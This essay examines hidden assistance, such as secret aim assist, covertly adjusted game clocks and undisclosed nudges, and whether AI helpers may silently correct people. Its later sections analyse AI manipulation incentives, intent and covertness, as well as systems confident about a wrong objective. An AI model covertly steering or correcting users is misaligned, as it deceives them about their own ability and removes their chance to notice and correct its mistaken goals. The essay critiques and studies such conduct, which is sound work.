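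Suppose a player's shots scatter to the left and right of the target's centre with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. About 38 per cent of them hit without help, and about 95 per cent hit with the larger cursor. With that cursor, a shot 5 pixels off and a shot 35 pixels off both score, so the player can't tell from the score which was better aimed. Only a player who knows about the help has a reason to ignore the score and look at where the crosshair was.

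Some kinds of help hide more of a person's error than others. Bullet magnetism bends the shot towards the target but leaves the crosshair where the player put it, so an attentive player can still see the error. Target gravity pulls the crosshair towards the target, so it also shrinks the error the player sees.

People can also adapt to altered controls without much awareness of the change. In 1997, Kagerer, Contreras-Vidal and Stelmach rotated a cursor's movement by 90 degrees relative to the hand's, either all at once or in small steps. When the rotation stopped, the small-step group made larger errors in the opposite direction, which suggests that they had adapted more fully. A driver who adapts to a secretly corrected steering wheel might likewise steer an ordinary car wrongly. But small steps also produce smaller errors during practice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of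 not noticing.

Hidden help may also lead people to overrate themselves. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people in which outside help led to overconfidence. People judged their ability more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose it. Hidden help often comes immediately, and the person receiving it doesn't choose it. Wu and colleagues found that scores with help overestimated later scores without it, and someone who doesn't know about the help has only the assisted scores to judge by. They may stop practising because they think they have mastered the skill.

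Finally, a person can't prepare for the end of help they don't know about. A learner who knows a car will stop correcting them on Friday can practise without corrections on Thursday. But they also need to know when the help will end. The people in Liu and colleagues' experiments could see their chatbot, but it disappeared without warning, so they couldn't prepare either.

### How not knowing could help

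The best-known argument on the other side comes from the psychologist Rich Masters, who studied skills that people acquire without being able to state the rules. In 1992, Masters had beginners practise golf putting over four sessions. Some received instructions on technique. Others had to call out random letters while they putted, which left them little attention for working out rules. In a fifth session, Masters put them under pressure with money and an assessment. The group that had called out letters kept improving, but the instructed group did not. Masters suggested that people under pressure try to control their movements with the rules they know, which disrupts a skill that would otherwise run smoothly.

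The letter group no longer called out letters in the last session, so some of their improvement may have come from having one less task. Hardy, Mullen and Jones (1996) addressed this by having some people keep calling out letters, and found a similar result. Calling out letters also makes people putt worse while they do it.

Maxwell, Masters and colleagues (2001) later changed the situation instead, by having some beginners start putting very close to the hole and gradually move back, while others started far away and moved closer. Those who started close made few mistakes at first, so they had little reason to form theories about their technique. Their putting later held up when they had to do a second task at the same time, whereas the other group's got worse.

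The golf study supports the idea that an altered situation can build a skill without the learner forming rules. It doesn't support hiding the alteration, because the golfers could see how far they were from the hole. A player may form no rules about aiming even if they know that a game enlarges its targets, and may form several wrong ones if they don't know.

Secrecy might also protect people's confidence. To test whether confidence improves learning, some researchers have misled people, for example by falsely telling them that they were doing better than others. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023), in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs has substantially exaggerated*, reanalysed experiments that raised learners' expectations in this and other ways. The average benefit was 0.54 standard deviations before they allowed for selective reporting and 0.26 afterwards,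 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.63. It fell to zero when they put back two extreme results they had left out. The effect also seems to vary a lot between experiments, so raising expectations may help in some cases and harm in others. This is a weak basis for keeping help secret, especially if learners will eventually have to find out how good they are.

Third, people who know that a machine may correct them might watch for its corrections instead of concentrating on the task. In the wrist study, players who noticed more of the help improved less on one test, but the study had only 12 players, so this result is not conclusive.

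### Hidden help with aiming

Game designers usually hide help to keep a match fair and enjoyable. In *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play*, Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues (2011) tested three kinds of aiming help on players of different abilities in a shooting-gallery game. Area cursors and target gravity significantly narrowed the gap in scores. The players learned about the help only afterwards. Weaker players said they had more fun when the help made them competitive, and they still approved of it for group play once they knew. People may therefore accept hidden help in hindsight, but the experiment did not test the players' aim without the help.

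In *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience in a Multiplayer First-Person Shooter Game*, Depping, Mandryk and colleagues (2016) compared the experience of players who knew that the game was helping the weaker player with that of players who did not. Gonçalves, Barros and colleagues (2024), in *The Trick is to Stay Behind?*, count this study among those suggesting that telling players about the help need not spoil a game and may make it seem fairer. But they also cite studies in which weaker players who knew about the help had lower self-esteem, less sense of achievement or less motivation. A learner who gives up because they know about the help loses practice, but none of these findings shows how often that happens.

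In *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?*, Sako, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) varied whether players got aiming help and whether they were told about it. Nine people, four of whom had disabilities affecting their arms or hands, played one-on-one shooting matches. The help reduced the average score gap between disabled and non-disabled players from 556 points to between 282 and 344. Disclosure made no notable difference to scores or to how players rated the matches, although seven of the nine thought that players should be told. With so few people, the study could have missed all but a very large effect of disclosure. It also measured how people played with the help on, not what they learned from it.

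*Does Helping Hurt?* (Gutwin, Vicencio-Moreira and Mandryk, 2016) compared people who played a shooting game with aiming help to people who played without it, then removed the help. According to Kostic and colleagues, the assisted group performed better and felt more competent while the help lasted. Once it was gone, the two groups' gains did not differ significantly. Similarly, suggestions did no detectable harm in Karny and colleagues' clicking game.

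A likely reason is that the players still had to find the target, move towards it and decide when to fire, and the help covered only the last part of the aim. But Kostic and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such techniques work "without hindering native aiming skill", because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large enough to matter. They also don't say whether Gutwin and colleagues' players knew about the help. Even if none of them did, comparing help with no help can't show what secrecy adds, because that would require a group that got the same help and knew about it.

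### Clocks and difficulty that adjust in secret

A game can also change its difficulty while someone plays. In *Adaptation in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) chose to alter the clock because people are poor at judging how much time has passed. They asked 42 people to score at least 300 points in 90 seconds in a shooting game. For 22 of them, the game compared their score with earlier players' scores four times. If they were ahead, the clock on the screen ran 1.4 times faster, and if they were behind, it slowed by the same factor. A game that seemed to take 90 seconds could therefore last from 72 to 108 seconds.

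Nobody reported noticing that the clock had been altered. Players with the altered clock felt more immersed in the game, averaging 121.05 on a questionnaire compared with 113.50 for players with the ordinary clock. Their game scores were not significantly higher on average, but they varied much less. The lowest was 258, compared with −106 among players with the ordinary clock.

A player who reaches 300 points in 108 seconds because the clock ran slow would have had about 250 after a true 90 seconds at the same rate. They leave the game believing they reached a target they would have missed. A strong player whose clock ran fast has done better than they think. Denisova and Cairns told everyone about the clock at the end, so these false beliefs didn't last. The study did not test whether players improved at the game.

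Players seem to misjudge their own ability when a game adjusts its difficulty to them. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence* describes three games, testing logic, movement and perception, in which people bet on whether they would succeed. Players could become highly overconfident when the difficulty adapted to their performance, compared with players for whom it varied at random. A game that gets easier after each failure helps players keep winning, and a player who takes those wins as a sign of skill will bet too much. The experiment compared two ways of setting difficulty, so it can't show whether telling players about the adjustment would have corrected their bets.

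Greater immersion doesn't always follow either. Robb and Zhang (2022) had 221 people play a game whose difficulty adapted to them, stayed constant or rose steadily. The adaptive group performed significantly better, but the groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or in flow, a state of complete absorption. The higher scores don't show that the adaptive group learned more, because the game was adjusting to them as they played.

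### Do nudges need to be secret?

Research on defaults, the options that apply unless someone chooses otherwise, suggests that a helper often doesn't need to keep a change secret for it to work. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had certain answers already selected. The researchers told some people about these defaults before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The defaults still influenced choices despite the disclosure.

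Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment with a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions, reported in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* They told some participants that the default might influence them, others its purpose, and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly changed its effect.

These results weaken the practical case for secrecy, because a helper may be able to disclose its help and still keep most of the assisted performance. But they concern single choices, in which there is little to learn. A person may also accept a default because it saves effort, which it still does after disclosure, whereas a driver who knows about a steering correction may push against it.

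Comparisons of disclosed and undisclosed nudges are harder to interpret because the average nudge may have little effect. In a meta-analysis, Mertens and colleagues (2022) estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, but Maier and colleagues (2022) estimated 0.04 after correcting the same data for publication bias. The true effects vary widely, and some nudges, including many defaults, clearly work. But if a nudge has only a small effect, only a very large experiment can show whether disclosure reduces it.

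Whether the effect outlasts the nudge is a separate question, and some of the best evidence on it comes from letters that compare a household's energy use with that of its neighbours. Allcott and Rogers (2014) found that when the letters stopped after two years, the savings faded by only 10 to 20 per cent a year. People may have formed better habits. Brandon and colleagues (2017) looked at homes in 38 such experiments after the original residents had moved out, and found that 35 to 55 per cent of the savings remained. The new residents had never received the letters, so the researchers attributed the remaining savings to changes in the home, such as more efficient equipment.

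A person who makes a lasting change to their surroundings can therefore show a lasting change in behaviour without having learned anything they could use elsewhere. The letters also stated their purpose openly, so they are evidence that some nudges have lasting effects, but not that hidden ones do.

### Nudges and boosts

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges, which target behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, from boosts, which target a person's competence. Under the test they propose, an intervention was a nudge if behaviour returns to what it was when the intervention ends, other things being equal, and a boost if the behaviour persists because the person has gained a competence. For example, putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria is a nudge, and teaching people a simple rule for choosing a balanced meal is a boost.

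Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also argue that boosts must be open to some extent, because people have to take part in acquiring a competence and can decline to. Most boosts are open in this way. A tennis game that secretly raises the net is harder to classify. It looks like a nudge because the player hasn't agreed to it, but if they keep the high shot and use it well in ordinary matches, they have gained a competence. The game then passes the test of removal without meeting the requirement of openness. The test of removal is more useful for judging whether skill transfers.

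An AI system can give a boost by finding a good strategy and explaining it. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) describe such a system in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*. They treat planning as a series of decisions about which piece of information to look up next. Each lookup takes time and effort, so the best strategy leads to good choices without lookups that aren't worth making. Reinforcement learning finds the strategy, and a second program turns it into step-by-step instructions in ordinary language.

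In the game the researchers use to study planning, people click on a map to reveal rewards, and pay for each click. The rewards furthest from the start vary the most, so it makes sense to look there early, but short-sighted planners start with the nearest ones. Becker and colleagues applied their method to two more realistic tasks, planning a cheap road trip and choosing a mortgage, and people who had the instructions did significantly better.

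However, the instructions stay on the screen while people decide, so these results measure assisted performance. Becker and colleagues count both such aids and training as boosts. They chose to support people during the decision partly because training on a simple task rarely transfers to harder problems. By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's standard, an aid that improves choices only while someone can read it hasn't yet given them a lasting competence. People may remember the instructions, but finding out would require testing them without the aid.

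Becker and colleagues contrast the aids with tutors that train people to plan on their own. One tutor praised good clicks and made people wait after poor ones, with longer waits for worse clicks. This improved their planning in a different environment, so changing the consequences of people's actions can help build a skill that transfers. But the changes were visible, and people could tell from the delay how good their last decision was.

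### Choosing one's own help

Another argument for openness is that people learn better when they control their own help, which they can't do if they don't know about it. Dozens of experiments seemed to support this. Researchers usually test it by pairing participants. One person chooses when to get feedback or use an aid, and their partner gets the same help at the same moments without a choice. Any difference in learning should come from having the choice, not from the amount of help.

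In a 1997 experiment by Janelle and colleagues, people practised throwing tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand. Those who could ask for feedback on their technique later threw more accurately, and with better form, than partners who received it on the same schedule without choosing when. Many later studies also found that giving learners a choice helped, even when the choice had nothing to do with the skill, such as the colour of a golf ball.

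Much of this benefit disappears after correcting for publication bias. In *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) pooled results from 2,061 people tested at least 24 hours after practice. The average advantage of choice was 0.44 standard deviations, but it was 0.54 in published experiments and 0.003 in unpublished ones. The team estimated that a non-significant result was only 6 per cent as likely to be available as a significant one. Correcting for this reduced the advantage to about 0.11.

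The 2023 reanalysis by McKay and colleagues gave an even lower estimate, 0.03, with an interval from 0 to 0.25. In a preregistered experiment by Bacelar and colleagues, two hundred people practised tossing beanbags. Half of them had control over their feedback, and this gave them no advantage. Choice may still have a small benefit, but a designer shouldn't expect much from it alone.

There is less evidence on assistive devices, the kind of help that most resembles an AI correcting someone's movements. McKay and colleagues list only four experiments in which people chose when to use one, with 98 participants in all. The paired design also removes the effect of choice on how much help people get, which matters outside the laboratory. In the chess trial, students who could ask for tips took more and more of them and improved less.

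So the claim that choice itself improves learning is now a poor argument for disclosure. But there are other reasons to tell people about help. If they know about it, they can allow for it when they judge their own ability, practise without it before it ends, and notice when it serves a goal they don't share. The partners without a choice could also see the help they were getting, so these experiments did not test whether hiding it would have changed what they learned.

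### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies both varied whether people knew about the help and tested their unaided skill after a delay. The experiments on disclosure in games measured scores and enjoyment during play. Gutwin and colleagues removed the help, but their comparison group had received no help. Some experiments on AI do include a delay. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who had practised writing with an AI tool improved more on a test one day later than people who had practised without it. But those writers used the tool openly, and no group received the AI's help in secret.

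An experiment could use a drone simulator that corrects beginners' steering. One group would practise knowing about the corrections, a second would get the same corrections without being told, and a third would get none. The next day, everyone would fly without help. Just before this test, the researchers would tell half of each group that the software would not correct them. Comparing the first two groups would help separate the possible effects of secrecy.

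| Effect of secrecy during practice | Secret group's result if warned | Secret group's result if not warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same as open group | Same as open group |
| Leaves people unprepared for the help to end | Same as open group | Worse |
| Teaches the wrong movement | Worse | Worse |
| Keeps attention on the task | Better | Better, unless the loss of help surprises them |

The researchers could also ask people to predict their scores before the test, which would show whether the group helped in secret overrated itself. A further flight under pressure would test Masters's idea that skills learned without rules hold up better. The study still needs the group that practised without corrections, because open and secret help could teach equally well but less than ordinary practice.

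## Hidden control: when correcting someone through their surroundings wrongs them

Suppose the drone experiment found that people learn just as much from secret corrections as from open ones. A pilot who discovered the secret a month later might still be angry. They would have no complaint about their flying, so the complaint would have to concern how the software had treated them. The software's designers might defend it with an argument like this:

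1. The person is making a mistake by their own standards.
2. The system knows what would be better.
3. Changing the situation leaves the person free to act as they like.
4. The person ends up better off.
5. So the system may change the situation without telling them.

The best-known arguments for such a defence come from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who advocated nudges. They wrote mainly about governments and employers, which set one default for thousands of people. An AI system can watch one person and adjust to them, which makes some steps in the defence easier to justify and others harder.

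### Mistakes by one's own standards

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein want to steer people only towards what makes them better off "as judged by themselves". Someone who resolves every morning to spend less time on social media but scrolls until 2 a.m. every night is failing at their own goal, so an assistant that moves the app somewhere less convenient isn't imposing anyone else's.

But at two in the morning, the same person may say that they are enjoying themselves. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that economists who correct choices for bias assume there is a perfectly rational agent inside each person, and that psychology gives little reason to believe this. If there is no such agent, the helper has to choose between two sincere wishes. The person's regrets may be a good reason to favour what they want in the morning, but the helper is then judging how they should live,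 not just correcting an error.

Hong and colleagues write that people may play the cooking game badly because of biases or because they lack information. In the tests where tomato soups earned double, players may have lacked only information, since those who hadn't heard about the bonus made no mistake under the scoring they knew.

Even if the players wanted the highest possible score and would have chosen tomatoes had they known about the bonus, telling them "tomato soups earn double today" would have solved the problem. They would also have known when to stop favouring tomatoes. A player who has only learned to avoid the onions has no reason to return to them when the bonus ends.

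Hong and colleagues had a reason to leave the sentence out, because they were studying whether software could influence people through its actions. The designer of a kitchen robot usually has no such reason. Still, information does little to prevent some mistakes, such as scrolling until two in the morning, because the person already knows the time.

Sometimes there is also no time to speak. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thinks that a bystander may pull back someone about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. A car that brakes just before a collision is in the same position as the bystander who has no time to give a warning, but a car that corrects every clumsy turn could notify the driver at any point in the journey.

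### Knowing the route but not the destination

An AI system often has better information than the person about how to reach a goal. It can find, for example, a better planning strategy than most people use, or a faster line to drive round a bend. Withholding that information seems wrong, and a small change in the person's surroundings may convey it more quickly than an explanation would.

The helper can't learn from any of this what the person wants. Hong and colleagues call influence over people "a double-edged sword", warning that an agent can make people worse off if it doesn't understand their values and gets them to do "better" at the wrong objective. Their example is recommender systems, the software that picks the next post or video, which have wasted people's time and, they write, contributed to polarisation. They want future agents to have a proper sense of their own uncertainty.

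Uncertainty about the goal affects whether the helper should speak up. Suppose it guesses the person's goal correctly 90 per cent of the time. A change that serves the goal is worth 10 points, and one that doesn't costs 20. If the helper makes its changes silently, they are worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points on average. If it announces each change and the person cancels the bad ones, the average is 9 points minus the cost of the interruption. In general, with a probability *p* of guessing correctly and a loss *L* from a wrong change, announcing is better when the interruption costs less than

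(1 − *p*)*L*.

That is 2 points here. If the helper were right 99 per cent of the time, it would be only 0.2 points. A person might then reasonably prefer silence to constant messages.

The calculation assumes that people cancel only the bad changes. If they also cancelled a fifth of the good ones, announcing changes would yield 7.2 points before deductions for interruptions, which leaves almost no advantage over making them silently. But the helper also has to estimate its own accuracy, *p*. If its training gave it the wrong objective, it may estimate 99 per cent and be wrong nearly every time, and a person who doesn't know about the changes can't correct it.

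### Free to choose

Thaler and Sunstein point out that surroundings always influence people. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and a kitchen has to keep its plates somewhere. If no arrangement is neutral, one chosen to help people seems better than one left to chance. A nudge also leaves every option available, so people who want another dish can still take it.

Many silent corrections don't meet that last condition. A robot that stands in front of the onions removes an option, at least for the moment. Software that alters a steering signal produces a turn the driver didn't make.

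Even when every option stays open, the fact that no arrangement is neutral doesn't justify every kind of influence. The plates in a kitchen have to go somewhere, but nothing has to watch a particular cook and move a plate again whenever they ignore it. People can learn to work around a badly designed kitchen because it stays the same, but a helper that adapts can keep its influence, as Sagheb and colleagues' robots did over more than 25 interactions. Hausman and Welch (2010) argue that shaping someone's choices can also reduce their control over their own deliberation, even if it removes none of their options.

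### Better off overall

Changing people's surroundings can raise their scores, and a benefit such as a healed shoulder can last even if the person learns nothing. But the scores don't measure the practice people miss, and someone who doesn't know about the help can't notice this loss.

The harm can also be too small to notice in any one instance. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which is mainly about chatbots, makes this point about platforms that keep people scrolling when they would rather stop. On a given day, people may only miss a chance to do the laundry, but over time they can lose years. Similarly, a learner driver loses almost no practice when a system corrects one turn, but could lose most of it over a thousand corrections. A system that assesses each correction separately could still make all thousand.

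### From a good change to a secret one

Even if the first four steps are true, they support only making the change, not hiding it. A surgeon who knows that an operation will help, and is right that the patient would want it, still has to ask. Secrecy needs a separate reason, such as that telling the person would spoil the effect. For defaults, at least, disclosure usually seems to weaken the effect very little.

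Thaler and Sunstein don't defend secrecy either. They adopt a publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, which rules out any policy that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. The principle is weaker than a requirement to tell the person affected. A carmaker could meet it by describing its steering corrections on a website, but a driver who never saw the description would still think the good turns were their own.

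The argument therefore works best for emergencies and for changes so minor that a message about each one would be a nuisance. For minor changes, the helper could still tell people once that it makes them. The argument doesn't work for weeks of unannounced correction, which is what angered the pilot.

### What makes influence manipulative

The pilot might call the software manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what that means. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision-making. People usually know when someone is threatening them or offering them reasons, but they don't notice a manipulator's influence and couldn't easily notice it.

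*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) calls this the most influential view and accepts that more secrecy on average means more manipulation. But it offers the guilt trip as a counterexample. A parent who sighs, "Don't worry about me, I'll be fine here by myself", may be manipulating their child without fooling anyone.

Other writers look at how the influence works. Sunstein has proposed that influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This could cover the guilt trip, which relies on pressure more than reasons. But it would also seem to cover handrails, which guide people without making them reflect and which few people object to. And it would seem to miss a fraudster who forges a company's accounts, since he needs the victim to read them carefully and reason well.

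*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2023) sets out four factors for judging software: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. To find a system's incentives, an engineer can draw a diagram with one arrow from the system's action to the person's behaviour and another from that behaviour to the system's reward. If both arrows exist, the system can gain by changing that behaviour. In the cooking game, the incentive is clear because the AI blocks the onions, the partner turns to the tomatoes and the score goes up.

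Carroll and colleagues add that the incentive depends on how easily the system can influence people. It is weak if the system has little effect on anyone, but often exists where influence takes little effort. A robot, for example, can move a plate by taking a few steps.

Intent is harder to establish in a machine. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman cite a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. This definition excludes software that influences people only by accident. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that we could instead look at what the designers or users intended, or ask whether someone could have foreseen the effect, as courts do in negligence cases.

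Carroll and colleagues count a system as manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly, even if it does no harm. The table applies all three accounts to a coach, a car and a phone assistant, assuming that nobody asked the car or the assistant to do what it does.

| Case | Hidden influence on a decision? | Fails to engage reflection? | Incentive, intent and covertness? |
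|---|---|---|---|
| A coach narrows the pitch | No, players can see the lines | No, players have to work out how to use the space | No, because it isn't covert |
| A car silently corrects a learner's steering | Not on the turn, but perhaps on a later decision to drive alone | Partly, since the learner reasons normally from false evidence | Depends on what the car is planning for |
| An assistant silently hides a distracting app | Yes | Yes, though it may also stop an impulse from taking over | Yes |

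The coach passes every test, even without explaining why the pitch is narrow. The assistant fails them, though less clearly on the test about reflection. A bright icon also gets people to act without thinking, and hiding it may help them consider what they want to do. That is a good reason to hide the app, but the assistant could explain this to the user and then hide the app with their agreement.

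The car is the hardest case. If it chooses each correction only for its effect on the current turn, it isn't planning to change the driver, so it isn't manipulative under Carroll and colleagues' definition. The driver may still come to believe that they steer far better than they do. Now suppose engineers make the car also aim to teach, and it secretly lets through the mistakes the driver will learn most from. It then plans to change the driver and hides this, so it counts as manipulative.

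That seems backwards, since the second driver is learning and the first may have a false idea of their own skill. The first driver's complaint is about deception, which can happen even if no one intended to change them. So manipulation is only one way silent help can wrong someone, and a designer who has ruled it out still has to consider what the person will believe about their own ability.

### Does lasting skill excuse the secret?

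Suppose the tennis game that secretly raises the net makes someone a better player, who uses the high shot sensibly in ordinary matches. They may be pleased when they find out about the net, much as the weaker players in Bateman and colleagues' shooting gallery still approved of the help after learning about it.

The player's later approval is some evidence that they didn't mind, but it can't justify the secrecy, because the designers didn't have that approval when they decided to keep the secret, and the player might have learned nothing. If a friend takes your savings without asking, invests them and returns them with a profit, you can still object that the money was yours to risk. The player has the same kind of complaint, though a much smaller one, because they risked only some hours of practice.

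A lasting skill would justify the secrecy more convincingly if the secrecy had produced it, but there is little evidence that secrecy has this effect. If players could have learned the same shot while knowing the net had been raised, the skill justifies raising the net but not hiding the change.

Skill does remove a different complaint, that a person can come to depend on help they don't know they have. They can't choose to keep or replace it, and they may struggle if the company that runs it closes. A player who has learned the shot avoids this problem because they no longer need the game.

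If the helper has misjudged the goal, a lasting change does more damage than one that disappears with the help, because the person carries it into other kitchens. Hong and colleagues write that changing a partner's underlying strategy can be more desirable than prompting particular actions, and for a shared goal that is often right. But a habit of reaching for tomatoes is useful only while tomatoes earn double. The helper therefore needs to be more careful about the goal when teaching than when prompting, and the person can't help check a goal they don't know about.

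### Agreeing in advance

People sometimes have good reason to consent to assistance they won't notice. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. He knew the danger, how the crew would restrain him and when they would untie him. Someone who accepts terms that allow an app to "personalise your experience" doesn't know what problem the app is meant to address, how it will influence them or when it will stop.

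A learner could agree to an arrangement closer to Odysseus's. To help them learn to land, they might let a flight simulator correct their steering during March without marking the corrections on the screen. They would see a record of the corrections at the end of each week and could switch them off. They wouldn't notice each correction, but the help wouldn't be fully concealed, because they would know that it existed and what it was for. They could treat their scores with caution and practise without help before April. Patients in drug trials similarly agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo.

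Consent this specific answers most of the pilot's complaint, but general consent doesn't, because people can't weigh changes that nobody has described to them. General consent also leaves the helper to decide which goals are covered, and the goal is what an AI system is most likely to get wrong.

Even specific consent can go out of date. A student who asks an assistant to hide an app until exams are over may find it still hidden in July. They may also ask for it back in the middle of revision, and the assistant then has to decide whether they have changed their mind or are giving in to the weakness they wanted help with. Odysseus's crew could ignore his pleas to be untied because the danger would pass within hours. A phone assistant could instead return the app after a wait of, say, ten minutes, with the length chosen by the student when they agree to the arrangement. This would stop most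 impulses and leave the student in charge.

One person's consent doesn't cover others whose surroundings change too. If two cooks share a kitchen and only one has agreed to let a robot move things, the other doesn't know why the plates keep changing places.

### What AI developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic wants its model Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can work out what is good for them, but also to help them in a way that reflects care for their "deep interests and intentions". An assistant that took only the second idea seriously could convince itself that it was right to correct users often without telling them.

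Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, and Claude should avoid it otherwise. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can give them the code unless they have said they want to improve. This leaves it to the person to say whether they want to get something done or learn to do it. Many people never think to mention this, and then Claude has to guess.

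Askell and Carlsmith propose a simple check on influence. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The check should catch an assistant that hides an app because it knows the user would object. It is less likely to catch one that is sure it is being kind. Such an assistant would be comfortable telling the user everything but might never do so, which would leave the user as uninformed as if it had meant to keep the secret.

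OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. A model that does this has more chances to correct people without telling them, because it acts on its own view of what they want. The revision names human agency as one of five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

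*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. One of the Spec's examples is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may raise this and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By this standard, an assistant would be wrong to quietly hold back the email, even if it had predicted the regret correctly.

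The German technology site KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), reports that under the Spec a model should also disclose its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when a case is unclear, sensitive or costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. Nor should the model treat a request made in one context as a permanent preference unless the user says so. Both rules fit the limits of advance consent, since the student who asked for an app to disappear before the exams didn't ask for it to stay hidden afterwards.

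Mowshowitz notes that, under the Spec, a model should work what it knows about the user into its answers silently or naturally where possible. KIberblick reports that the model should answer fully and correctly if someone asks how it used this information. This is reasonable for small adjustments, such as remembering that a user prefers metric units, but it protects people less well from silent correction, because someone who doesn't suspect they are being helped has no reason to ask.

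OpenAI's announcement of the February 2025 version, *sharing the latest model spec*, already stated that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". It is harder to say what a model should do when its only agenda is the user's own good, as when it silently makes a correction that helps them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

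Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and may not fully fit its specialised ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Both companies also wrote mainly for models that people talk to or give tasks to. A steering aid or a kitchen robot may run on software from a company that has published no such document.

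### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act applies to all such companies if they offer their systems in the EU. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they meet three conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to other people.

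Most silent correction would probably not meet the last condition, significant harm. A driver whose car silently corrects their steering for a month loses some practice, which is unlikely to count. But suppose they become so sure of their steering that they hire a van without the steering aid and crash. They made that decision on false evidence, and somebody may have been badly hurt. A court would still have to decide whether the aid was purposefully deceptive and whether the accident was reasonably likely.

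The threshold also permits some secrecy for a person's own good. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibition discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, since the lasting health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, adds that the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical practices, such as physical rehabilitation, that meet standards such as the patient's explicit consent. A wrist-exercise game that told patients about its hidden assistance and asked for their agreement would fit that description.

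The law therefore prohibits harmful manipulation and leaves complaints from people who were not harmed to other rules or to ethics. One practical reason for this limit is that a ban on every hidden influence would cover much of ordinary software design. But a threshold that requires a harmful decision may miss harm that builds up gradually, as with the driver who loses a little practice at every turn.

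### Giving people more options instead of steering them

A system could avoid many of these problems by not choosing a goal for the person at all. It could try to increase what they are able to bring about and let them decide what to do with it. Researchers call this quantity empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced the measure in 2005, defined it as the greatest amount of information that someone's actions can carry into the later state of the world. If each action has a certain result, this comes to

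empowerment = log₂(number of different results the person can bring about).

Suppose a cook can bring about eight different results in the next minute, which gives them 3 bits of empowerment. If the robot blocks the onions, leaving only four possible results, the cook's empowerment falls to 2 bits. If the robot instead puts a plate nearby, making 16 results possible, it rises to 4 bits. A robot with this aim would move the plate and not block the onions, and it would gain nothing if the cook then chose to plate the food.

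*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. Levine and Dragan worked on both this paper and the cooking study. The assistant completes the obvious parts and stops when it reaches a real decision, which it detects by its own uncertainty about what comes next. Most assistants instead try to infer what the person wants and pursue it.

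In a simplified version, the model might assign a probability of 0.95 to its next line, 0.9 to the line after that and 0.3 to the third. The probability that it has everything right is then 0.95 after one line, about 0.86 after two and about 0.26 after three. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would write two lines and leave the third to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, and it made fewer suggestions.

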